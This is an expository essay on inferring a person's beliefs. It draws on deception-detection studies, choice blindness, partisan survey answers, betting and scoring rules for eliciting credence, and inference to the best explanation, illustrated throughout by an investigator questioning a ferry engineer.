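*Examination dialogue* (Walton, 2006) studies conversations in which one party questions another, sometimes antagonistically, to find out what the other knows. The best-known example is the cross-examination of a witness. The examiner tries to extract information and to test whether it is reliable, by comparing each answer with the witness's other statements, her past actions and known facts. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* describes how sharp questions can steer someone towards a contradiction, as Socrates' questions did.

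The investigator might find that the engineer told a colleague in March that the plating worried her, that the pumps run every night according to the ship's log, and that she turned down a free crossing. Each finding is hard to reconcile with her announcement, but none proves that she lied. She may have changed her mind since March, or she may not have known about the pumps. When two of her statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the investigator cannot tell from the contradiction alone which one, or whether she believed either when she made it.

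Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, list what a listener might conclude when a speaker says something the listener thinks is false. They distinguish the cases by what the speaker believes and whether she has an ulterior motive, a goal that outranks telling the truth. An engineer who says the ferry's hull is sound is sincerely mistaken if she believes it and has no such motive. She is lying if she thinks the hull is unsound and wants to keep the owner's business. If she neither knows nor cares, she is bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, and if she is telling the investigator what she supposes he wants to hear, she is pandering. She could also mislead him with a true statement, by mentioning only that the ferry passed every official test. Isaac and Bridewell call this paltering, and checking her statements for falsehoods would not detect it.

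### Telling liars by their manner

People are only slightly better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying, though many think they could tell whether the engineer was. Levine (2018) notes, for example, that people everywhere believe liars avoid looking others in the eye. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 strangers, who spoke for a little under a minute, and half of the statements were lies. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

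Accuracy depended somewhat on conditions. Judges who saw the speaker without sound did barely better than chance, and earlier exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from 52% to 56%. Lies were harder to detect when the speaker had time to prepare, as the engineer has had. Judges who talked with the speaker did not do significantly better than onlookers, so the investigator gains little accuracy by asking the questions himself. Speakers who had a special reason to want to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so an honest engineer who fears for her licence may seem dishonest to him.

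Practice does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies with 16,537 subjects and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. Confidence was not significantly related to accuracy. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported later work by Bond and DePaulo on individual judges, in which the best score was about 75%, no higher than luck would produce among so many people guessing. Hartwig and Bond, in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), attributed the poor accuracy mainly to the evidence, since liars and honest people behave too much alike for any judge to do well.

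Outside the laboratory, an accusation of lying is probably even less reliable. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, considering that most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. If instead 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and judges recognise truths and lies at the same rates as before, they will identify 47 of the lies but also mistake 351 of the 900 truths for lies. Only about 12% of their accusations will be right.

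Most of these judges had only a stranger's words and manner to go on. Interviewers who can check the facts do much better if they reveal what they know at the right moment. Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had 82 police trainees each question a student about a mock theft, which half of the students had committed. Some trainees had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given a full account. They judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others, because guilty suspects who were unaware of the evidence tended to contradict it. The investigator should therefore ask the engineer about the pumps before mentioning the log.

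### Honest people who are wrong about their reasons

An answer can mislead even when the speaker is trying to tell the truth. This is a particular danger with the question "Why?", which both CB and cross-examination rely on heavily. *Asking the Right Question* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2008) describes examination dialogues as designed to discover a person's reasons for her beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves.

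The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct knowledge of the reasons for their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they offer a plausible theory about why someone would make such a choice, much as an onlooker would.

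Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, replied that the experimenters had discovered the effects of their manipulations by comparing many people, which no single participant could do. The shoppers may also have been right. If a shopper handled the stockings from left to right, and the last pair seemed softest because she had just touched it, its softness was her reason for choosing it and its position only explains why it seemed soft. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people are much more reliable when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know a good deal about what they currently feel, notice and intend. So their evidence counts much more against the engineer's explanation of why she holds her opinion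 than against her report of what it is.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall, Sverker Sikström and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% if we include those they later said they had suspected. Some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Researchers call the failure to notice such swaps "choice blindness".

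People can fail to notice when their moral answers are reversed, even though these should be harder to switch than a preference between two strangers' faces, which is slight and easy to forget. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire to reverse two of the answers that each of 160 people had just given. Of these people, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had originally said.

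Some participants may have noticed the swapped faces and been too polite to say so, but most of those who missed every swap said afterwards that they would certainly have noticed one, and seemed surprised to learn the truth. Claire Petitmengin, Anne Remillieux, Béatrice Cahour and colleagues (2013) raise a more serious challenge in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* They repeated the experiment with faces, and participants detected 80% of the swaps when a trained interviewer first helped them describe how they had made a choice. People may be able to recover more about their decisions than they volunteer, if the questioner is patient. If the investigator simply asks the engineer why she thinks the ferry is sound, the engineer may sincerely cite the official tests even though the captain's confidence persuaded her.

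### Answers that show which side someone is on

People sometimes answer a factual question to show loyalty. In the United States, for example, Democrats and Republicans tend to give answers that flatter their own party when asked whether unemployment or inflation rose under a particular president. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments that tested how far people believed such answers by offering some participants, chosen at random, a reward for correct ones. In one experiment, the chance to win a $200 gift certificate reduced the average gap between the parties by about 55%. In another, small cash payments for correct answers reduced it by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Apparently, many people who had given a partisan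 answer were aware that they didn't know the correct one.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, likewise found that rewarding accuracy roughly halved partisan bias in answers about the economy. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which photograph had more people in it. They asked just after Trump's inauguration. The 2009 crowd was obviously larger, yet 15% of Trump voters chose the 2017 photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Carelessness might explain the 2%, but it could hardly explain the difference between the two groups.

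Some strange answers may be sincere rather than cheering, though. Adam Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, studied Republicans who said that Obama was a Muslim and Democrats who said that federal officials had known in advance about the attacks of 11 September 2001. He ran several experiments designed to discourage people from endorsing these rumours just to make a point, and the answers hardly changed. Someone who has never looked up the inflation rate can give an answer out of party loyalty and drop it for a dollar, but she may actually believe a rumour she has heard and repeated for years.

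Paying participants for correct answers may also fail to reveal what they believe. The researcher pays for the answer that he will mark as correct, so a participant who distrusts the government's statistics can earn the money by repeating them. Her paid answer would then be further from her belief than her unpaid one. Participants give both answers to an audience and may tailor them to it, so a smaller partisan gap under payment does not by itself prove that the paid answers are the sincere ones.

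### What better questions cost

The investigator can improve on a direct question in several ways, each with a drawback. The easiest is to ask again in different words, which may show that an answer was rehearsed or that the engineer had misunderstood. But rewording a question can change its meaning. In *Experiments in Wording Questions*, Donald Rugg (1941) reported that 54% of Americans with an opinion thought the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% thought it should not allow them, although forbidding and not allowing are logically equivalent. If the engineer agrees that the ferry is "seaworthy" but hesitates over "safe", she may be hiding something, or she may just mean different things by the two words.

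He could also question her indirectly by asking what most engineers would say about a ferry in this condition. She can answer without admitting anything about herself, and may draw on her own opinion. But she may also accurately report what her colleagues think while disagreeing with them.

Another indirect method is to ask questions that a liar does not expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Aldert Vrij, Sharon Leal, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had had lunch together, some of whom were lying. The liars had prepared for the obvious questions but did not expect to have to describe or draw the restaurant's layout. By comparing the two partners' answers, the researchers could classify up to 80% of pairs correctly. The investigator might ask the engineer and her assistant to sketch where each of them stood while testing the plating.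 This could reveal that they never carried out the test, but it can't be used to check their opinion about the result, because an opinion has no physical layout to draw.

Survey researchers use list experiments to measure embarrassing opinions without requiring anyone to admit to them. *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"* (James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens, 1997) describes one. Interviewers read some people a list of three things, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked how many, but not which, made them angry. Others heard the same list with a fourth item, a black family moving in next door. White southerners gave an average of 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the long one. Because people were randomly assigned to the lists, the difference of 0.42 implies that about 42% of white southerners were angry about the fourth item.

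List experiments are less precise than direct questions. Suppose that 30% of a population hold an embarrassing opinion, and that each of three harmless items applies to half the population, independently of everything else. If 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. In a list experiment on the same people, it would be about 11 points, because the answers to the harmless items add noise and only half the people hear the embarrassing item. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared list experiments with direct questions and found that people's reluctance to answer honestly usually shifts the results by less than 10 points. A list experiment can therefore introduce a larger error than the one it removes.

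A list experiment could tell the harbour authority roughly how many engineers have passed a vessel they thought unsound. It could not tell the investigator whether this engineer has done so, because it protects people precisely by making their individual answers uninformative. Payment for accuracy can be aimed at one person, but the investigator must eventually find out the right answer in order to pay for it, and a badly designed payment rewards exaggeration. (Scoring rules are formulas that avoid this second problem.)

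### The liar who never slips

None of these methods is reliable against someone who can keep her answers consistent. Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon show why with a formal model in *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues*. A questioner asks about a series of arguments, and the responder accepts each one, denies it or refuses to comment. The questioner wins if he can work out a view the responder has withheld or prove that her replies cannot all be correct, and must otherwise concede.

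In their example, argument x is an objection to y, y to z, and z to x. We can suppose that x and z rest on safety and y on cost. An objection fails only if the responder ranks the value it rests on below the value behind the argument it attacks. If she puts safety first, y's objection to z fails, so z stands and defeats x, which leaves y standing too. If she puts cost first, x's objection to y fails, so y stands and defeats z, which leaves x standing. Either way, she must accept y and exactly one of the other two, so the questioner will catch her if she denies y. But if she puts safety first and says that she accepts x and denies z, her replies are the same as those of an honest person who puts cost first, so the questioner can't tell that she is lying.

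Larger cases are harder for the liar, because deciding whether she can safely refuse to comment on a given argument is a coNP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every large case. She may well make a mistake in a long examination. However, she can avoid most of this calculation by imagining an engineer who sincerely thinks the ferry is sound and answering as that engineer would. If she succeeds on every question, her commitment store will be identical to the sincere engineer's. Any test that uses only their answers must then clear both women or accuse both, however many questions the investigator asks. A single slip would expose her, but he cannot infer from the absence of slips that she is honest.

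He might still distinguish them with evidence that does not come from her answers. If her answers conflict with the log, the plating or the colleague who remembers March, she has to explain that too, although a sincere engineer could have been mistaken about the same facts. Her conduct may be better evidence, especially if he can offer her a choice in which she would lose something by pretending to trust the ferry.

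## Measuring belief through choices and bets

A bet can be a choice of this kind. Suppose the investigator offers the engineer a ticket that pays £100 if the ferry sinks this season and nothing if it doesn't. If her credence in sinking is *p*, the ticket is worth £100 × *p* to her on average, so if she would pay at most £10 for it, he can conclude that her credence is 0.1. To pretend that she trusts the ferry completely, she would have to turn the ticket down even at £1, giving up an average gain of £9.

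Some people have gone further and defined credence by such prices. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti put forward this view, called the betting interpretation, in the 1930s. It holds that someone believes a proposition to degree 0.1 if she would pay up to 10p for a bet that pays £1 if the proposition is true, and would sell the same bet for 10p or more. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with measuring mass. A lump of iron has no numbers inside it, but it has a mass of two kilograms if it balances two copies of a standard kilogram. The bet corresponds to the balance, and the £1 prize to the standard weight. The textbook calls the interpretation indefensible, partly because people do not value money in proportion to its amount.

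### Ramsey's method

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to avoid the problem with money. He took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Because people's actions also depend on what they want, he had to work out their beliefs and desires from the same choices. He started with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity does not in itself affect how much the agent values any outcome.

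For the engineer, "this coin will land heads" will probably do. The investigator offers her a choice between two gambles. One gives her a car if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. Let *h* be her credence in heads, *C* the value she puts on the car and *N* the value she puts on getting nothing. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, then

*hC* + (1 − *h*)*N* = *hN* + (1 − *h*)*C*, which simplifies to (2*h* − 1)(*C* − *N*) = 0.

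She would rather have the car than nothing, so *C* − *N* is not zero and *h* must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give this derivation in general form.

The investigator can now use the coin to measure her desires. He sets the value of nothing at 0 and the value of the car at 1. If she finds a motorbike exactly as good as a coin toss between the car and nothing, its value is 0.5. If she finds a bicycle exactly as good as a toss between the motorbike and nothing, its value is 0.25. Finally, he offers her the car if the ferry sinks and nothing otherwise. If she ranks this level with the bicycle, her credence in sinking is 0.25, assuming that the car would be worth as much to her whether or not the ferry sank. In general,

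credence = (value of the bet − value of losing) ÷ (value of winning − value of losing).

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) calls this the betting formula. No money has changed hands, so her feelings about large and small sums don't matter.

### What a representation theorem shows

The method works only if her choices are consistent. For example, if she prefers the car to the motorbike and the motorbike to the bicycle, she must prefer the car to the bicycle. Ramsey and, later, the American statistician Leonard Savage listed such conditions and proved what we now call representation theorems. These theorems show that if an agent's preferences among a rich enough range of gambles meet all the conditions, then there are credences that obey the laws of probability, and values for the outcomes, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value.

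The theorem lets us describe the engineer as having a credence of 0.25, but not conclude that anything in her head corresponds to that number. A program that looked up each of its choices in a long table could meet the theorem's conditions without containing an estimate of anything. An interpretationist may be content with the description, but a representationalist will want to know whether the engineer stores anything that functions as a credence. Ramsey later seems to have become more cautious. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up his psychological reading of these probabilities and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

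Real people often break the conditions. To adapt an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the engineer might pay 40p for a £1 bet that the ferry will sink in the first half of the season and 20p for a £1 bet that it will sink in the second half, yet charge only 50p to sell a £1 bet that it will sink at some point in the season. If she makes all three deals, she loses 10p whatever happens. The investigator also would not know what credence in sinking to assign her, because her first two prices imply 0.6 and her third implies 0.5. Elliott accepts that people do not obey expected utility theory exactly, but points out that most rival theories keep its basic link between credence and preference and add corrections, for instance for attitudes to risk.

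### Paying for an honest number

Finding the price at which an agent is indifferent can take many offers. A scoring rule is quicker because the agent reports a number *q* as her credence, and her payment depends on *q* and on what happens.

An obvious rule would pay her £100 × *q* if the ferry sinks and £100 × (1 − *q*) if it doesn't. If her credence is 0.1, an honest report earns £82 on average (0.1 × £10 + 0.9 × £90). But a report of 0 earns £90, so the rule pays her to exaggerate her confidence in the ferry. The quadratic scoring rule avoids this. As a fraction of £100, it pays 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the ferry sinks and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. If her true credence is *p*, her expected payment is

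*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*² = 1 − *p* + *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

She controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average payment, therefore does best by reporting her true credence.

The formula also implies that lying costs her little. Reporting a probability 0.1 away from the one she believes costs her £1 on average. If she thought the chance of sinking was 0.4 and reported 0.02, she would lose £14.44 on average, which she would happily pay to keep a contract worth £5,000.

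Even an engineer with nothing to hide may misreport her credence if she is averse to risk. Suppose the value she places on a payment is proportional to its square root, so that a payment four times as large is worth only twice as much to her. If her true credence is 0.1, she does best by reporting about 0.17. An honest report would bring her £19 if the ferry sank and £99 if it didn't, while a report of 0.17 would bring her £31 or £97. She prefers to give up £2 in the likely case for £12 more in the unlikely one. Risk aversion also affects ordinary bets. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who owns £1 and values money by its logarithm thinks rain is 50% likely, but should still refuse to pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. An observer who ignored risk aversion would wrongly infer from the refusal that the person's credence was below 0.4.

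### When the prize is worth more in one outcome

The value of money can also depend on the very event in question. Suppose the engineer will lose her licence if the ferry sinks, and each pound will then be worth three times as much to her as it would be otherwise. Her credence in sinking is 0.1. If she buys a ticket that pays £1 if it sinks, at a price of *x* pounds, she either gains 1 − *x* pounds that are each worth 3 to her or loses *x* pounds that are each worth 1. She is indifferent when

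0.1 × 3 × (1 − *x*) = 0.9 × 1 × *x*, which gives *x* = 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25.

A colleague with a secure income and a credence of 0.25 would name the same price. Further small money bets on the sinking won't distinguish the two women, because their choices depend only on the product of credence and value in each outcome. The products are 0.3 and 0.9 for the engineer and 0.25 and 0.75 for her colleague, a ratio of one to three in both cases. Both descriptions fit the same preferences equally well, so a representation theorem can identify a single set of credences only if we assume that a prize is worth the same however things turn out.

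In an extreme case from the philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, someone is about to bet on a fair coin. She knows that if it is going to land heads, all the money in the bet will be counterfeit. Her credence in heads is one half, but she won't pay a penny of real money to bet on it.

Ramsey allowed for this by treating outcomes as complete situations. His investigator would use the coin to measure how much the engineer values "a car, with the ferry sunk" and, separately, "a car, with the ferry afloat". But nobody can really offer to sink a ferry if a coin lands heads, so she could only say what she would choose, and the investigator would again be relying on her word.

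### Bets that change the belief

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that offering someone a bet can alter the credence it is meant to measure. This problem would remain even if money had a fixed value. Ramsey had noticed it too, and compared it to the way a charge used to measure an electric field disturbs the field.

Suppose the engineer's credence that the ferry will sink is 0.02, and the captain, who has seen the bilges, asks to buy a ticket from her that pays £100 if it does. She will wonder what he knows. If her credence rises to 0.05, she won't sell for less than £5. That price reflects her credence now, but the aim was to measure her credence before he asked. Sometimes an offer distorts the price without changing the credence. If a bookmaker lets her name the odds but will choose afterwards which side of the bet she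 must take, she learns nothing about the ferry, but she may still refuse because she suspects that he knows more than she does.

Making the bet can also affect whether she wins. Rabinowicz and Eriksson give the example of someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight but would lie awake if she had money on it. Bets on one's own actions are even less reliable as measures of belief. The engineer may think it only 10% likely that she will inspect the ferry again by Friday. If she is offered a ticket for £500 that pays £1,000 if she does, she may buy it and carry out the inspection. If she is offered the same odds with a £1 prize, she won't bother. She has a credence about whether she will inspect the ferry, but there is no single set of odds at which she would bet on it.

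A bet roughly measures her credence that the proposition would be true if she bet on it, given that someone has offered her the bet. This equals her ordinary credence only when the offer gives her no evidence about the proposition and her betting has no bearing on whether it is true. An investigator could prevent the offer from being evidence by sending the same printed list of bets to every engineer in the port, so that nobody learns anything from receiving it. He can do little about the effect of betting except avoid bets on things she can influence.

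### The monk who does not care

In 2007 Eriksson and the philosopher Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain he sees is Everest and not K2. The monk is indifferent among all things, so no odds would make him prefer betting to not betting. If such a monk is possible, having a credence cannot simply consist in having certain preferences.

Elliott is willing to grant that the monk is possible, and thinks it misses the point to reply that even a monk would have some preferences. The example refutes the view that someone's credences are nothing more than her preferences at the time, but Elliott doubts that many people ever held that view. A more careful account can still use preferences to explain why it makes sense to measure the strength of credences on a scale from 0 to 1, and to say that one credence is twice another. The betting formula supplies an explanation, because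 an agent who is two-thirds confident values a bet two-thirds of the way from losing to winning. A credence can be the kind of state that has this effect in people who want things, even if it never does in the monk, who wants nothing, just as an object can have a mass of two kilograms when there is no balance to put it on.

This seems right as a defence of the link between credence and choice, but it doesn't let an investigator measure the monk's credences by bets. It also leaves room for other signs of belief. The philosopher David Christensen has objected that credences do more than guide choices, and Elliott allows that there may be more to having a credence than whatever explains its numerical scale. So when someone's choices are uninformative, an observer can look at how surprised she is or what she infers.

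### Whether payment improves the answers

Economists have tried to remove the effect of risk aversion by rewarding people with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of varying sums of money. Under the binarised scoring rule, the quadratic formula given above sets the agent's chance of winning based on her report. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so how she values larger and smaller sums no longer matters. She has the best chance of winning if she reports her belief honestly.

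Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on students. They told each student the chance, say eight in ten, that they had picked a red urn and not a blue one, and then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. The correct answer was the figure the student had just been given. The experimenters told everyone that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning an $8 prize. Students who also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances gave a wrong figure 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. Only 15% of the students who saw these details were right every time, compared with 50% of the others.

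When the true chance was not 50%, the wrong answers of the better-informed students tended to move towards 50%, and the payoffs may explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 reduces her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This looks like a good trade, but it lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83%. When Danz and colleagues let another 162 students choose directly among such pairs of chances, without asking about their beliefs, most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

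Errors of this size can change a study's conclusions. In another experiment, men were about 15 percentage points more confident than women of winning an arithmetic tournament when participants had not seen the payoff details. When participants had seen them, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, people also made more false reports when they saw the details (39.2%) than when they didn't (25.6%). Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review many such tests and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

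All the students in the urn experiment could win the prize, so it shows the harm done by explaining a complicated payment, not by paying. Studies that compare paid with unpaid answers disagree. Gächter and Renner (2010) found that people in a game about contributing to a common fund had more accurate beliefs when paid for accuracy. But Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the field and found that complex methods did not systematically do better than simply asking. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two such methods with unpaid questions and found that the paid methods demanded much more mental effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, the binarised rule also produced larger errors. Burdea and Woon (2022) suggest that, online, people's understanding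 of the task and their effort matter more than the rule's theoretical merit.

Simple payments may do better. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) asked people to forecast inflation over the coming year. Some received a flat fee, while others could earn a $10 bonus for a perfect forecast, halved for each percentage point of error. With the bonus, the average forecast fell from 6.1% to 2.7%, much closer to what professionals expected, and disagreement fell by about a third. Participants offered the bonus also spent longer on the task.

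More accurate forecasts are not necessarily better measurements of belief. People who think harder because of a bonus may form a new opinion, in which case the paid answer is a poor record of what they believed when they opened the survey. However, the paid forecasts were more closely related to people's spending plans, as one would expect of the beliefs that guide action. A later part of the experiment is less convincing because Drobot and colleagues paid $10 multiplied by the probability a participant had given to the range that turned out to contain the true figure. Like the first rule offered to the engineer, this rewards exaggeration, since a participant does best by assigning all the probability to the most likely range. The tighter spread of these answers may therefore reflect the payment rather than greater certainty.

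Bauer, Dong and Jiao (2025), in *Sustainability Preferences*, also compared beliefs with choices. Investors' unpaid answers on a rating scale did not predict how they allocated their money, whereas return expectations from two paid methods did. But the paid and unpaid questions differed in form, so payment may not fully explain this result.

### When to offer a choice and when to ask

Danz and colleagues recommend cruder questions with starker rewards. The investigator could ask whether the engineer's credence is above some level that matters, such as 5%, instead of asking for an exact figure. He offers her a choice between £500 if the ferry fails its next independent survey and £500 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 5 red balls and 95 white ones. If she chooses the ferry, she presumably thinks it more than 5% likely to fail. The prize is the same either way, so her attitude to risk doesn't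 matter, and there is no formula to misunderstand. The survey will settle the question soon, and she can't influence the result.

He still has to consider how a failed survey would affect her need for money. If she would then need it three times as badly, she would choose the ferry at any credence in failure above about 1.7%. Pride could push her the other way, since choosing the ferry means betting against her own inspection. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes experiments showing that people like to bet on themselves, which biases the beliefs researchers infer from such bets. The paper's remedy is to have people choose between bets on their own performance in two tasks. The investigator could likewise have the engineer choose between bets on two ferries she has inspected, though he would learn only which one she trusts more.

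A choice like this is better evidence of what she believes than her answer is when she has a reason to lie and would lose more by choosing against her belief than she would gain from the lie. It helps if the choice is private, so that the owner can't punish her for betting against his ferry. If she has no reason to lie, asking her is easier and probably no less accurate. Asking is also better when she objects to gambling, or when nothing will ever settle the bet.

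Bets are of limited use in finding out whether she lied, because they can show at most what she thinks now. Whether she lied depends on what she thought on the day of the announcement, when she was offered a free crossing but no bet.

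## Inferring a belief as the best explanation

The investigator has to work backwards from what the engineer said and did to what she thought on the day of the announcement. He can't deduce what she thought, because the premises of a deductive inference guarantee its conclusion, and no list of her words and actions guarantees that she held a particular belief.

Simple induction, which extends an observed frequency to a new case, fails for another reason. If 96% of Flemish students speak both Dutch and French, we can infer that a particular Flemish student probably does too. The investigator could reason the same way if he knew how often engineers who decline a crossing distrust the hull. But to get that figure, someone would first have to establish what many engineers believed, and nobody can observe beliefs.

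The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates a third kind of inference, abductive inference, with two friends, Tim and Harry, who fell out after a row. When you hear that they have just been jogging together, you conclude that they have made up, because a reconciliation would explain the jogging better than anything else you can think of. Neither logic nor statistics supports this conclusion. Abductive inference can also lead to conclusions about things that nobody has observed. The astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier inferred that there was an eighth planet because it would explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and other astronomers later found the planet, Neptune.

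The philosopher Jonathan Adler argues that our ordinary trust in what people tell us rests on abduction. When someone asserts something, the best explanation is normally that she believes it on good grounds and wants us to believe it too. So anyone who heard the engineer's announcement without knowing about the fee could reasonably conclude that she trusted the ferry. Learning about the fee undermines that conclusion, even though it contradicts nothing they had heard. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises one adds.

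### Two meanings of "abduction"

Peirce, who coined the term "abduction", used it for an early stage of inquiry. In his schema, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, we notice a surprising fact, C, and see that C would be a matter of course if A were true, which gives us reason to suspect A. We then deduce what else would follow from A, check some of those consequences, and use induction to reach a verdict.

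Peirce thought that only abduction introduces new ideas. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema can't do so, because A appears in one of its premises, so the reasoner must already have thought of it. Perhaps abduction instead picks out the ideas worth testing, but Frankfurt doubted that it would exclude enough of them. The engineer's refusal would be a matter of course if she thought the hull was rotten, if she hated the sea or if she had quarrelled with the captain, so the schema gives the investigator reason to suspect all three.

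Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" to mean a way of supporting hypotheses that Gilbert Harman named "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Cabrera points out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that Harman's version requires comparing a hypothesis with its rivals, which Peirce's schema does not mention. Harman's version also has a stronger conclusion, that the best hypothesis is true and not merely that we have reason to suspect it is.

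Peter Lipton, the best-known defender of this kind of inference, described it as having two filters. We first use background knowledge to rule out explanations that are too implausible to consider. If a bottle of beer disappears from the fridge, for example, Cabrera suspects his wife and doesn't consider that aliens stole it. We then compare the remaining explanations by how simple they are, how much they explain and how well they fit with what we already know. Lipton added that the best remaining explanation must be good enough to believe.

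Nobody has made these standards very precise, and people can misapply them. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes greatly overrate the probability of simple explanations. Other experiments suggest that being able to explain how an event might happen makes people overestimate its probability. An investigator with a neat story about a corrupt engineer should be wary of how convincing he finds it.

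### Inferring that other people have minds

Philosophers have used similar reasoning to argue that other people have minds at all. Much of their debate concerns how far an observer must rely on his own experience, so it is also relevant to inferring particular beliefs.

The traditional argument is an analogy. John Stuart Mill argued in 1865 that other people have bodies like his and behave in similar ways. He knew that his own feelings required a body and caused such behaviour, so he concluded that other people have feelings too.

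One of the three standard objections is that nobody could check Mill's conclusion, even in principle. In an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alec Hyslop replies that scientists often can't check their hypotheses directly either, and that it seems irrelevant that their obstacle is practical while Mill's is logical. Hyslop and Frank Jackson had also pointed out that if we could verify a conclusion directly, we could also refute it directly, so the possibility of direct checking favours neither side.

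Critics also object that Mill generalised from a single case. Ayer replied that each of us has observed many connections between mental states and behaviour, but these all come from one person. A man who has often winced in pain has evidence that many winces accompany pain, but other people might still wince and feel nothing. Hyslop and Jackson therefore accept that the argument rests on one case, but argue that one case can be enough to establish a causal link. *Analogies and Other Minds* also defends some inferences from single cases, and holds that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of how analogies support conclusions.

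Hyslop thinks the causal link must run from brain states to mental states. If certain brain states cause pain in me, similar brain states should cause pain in you. To argue from similar behaviour to similar mental states, we would have to assume that similar effects have similar causes, and they often don't. The engineer might stay ashore because she doubts the hull or because she hates the sea. Hyslop's version may help to show that she has a mind, but the investigator can't use it to find out what she thinks of the ferry, because he doesn't know which of her brain states to compare with his.

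The third objection, which Norman Malcolm took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is to Mill's assumption that he knew from his own case what feelings are. If I had learned the word "pain" by attending to something that only I could observe, nobody could correct my use of it. There would then be no difference between using the word correctly and merely thinking I was, so there would be no such thing as using it correctly. Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument works.

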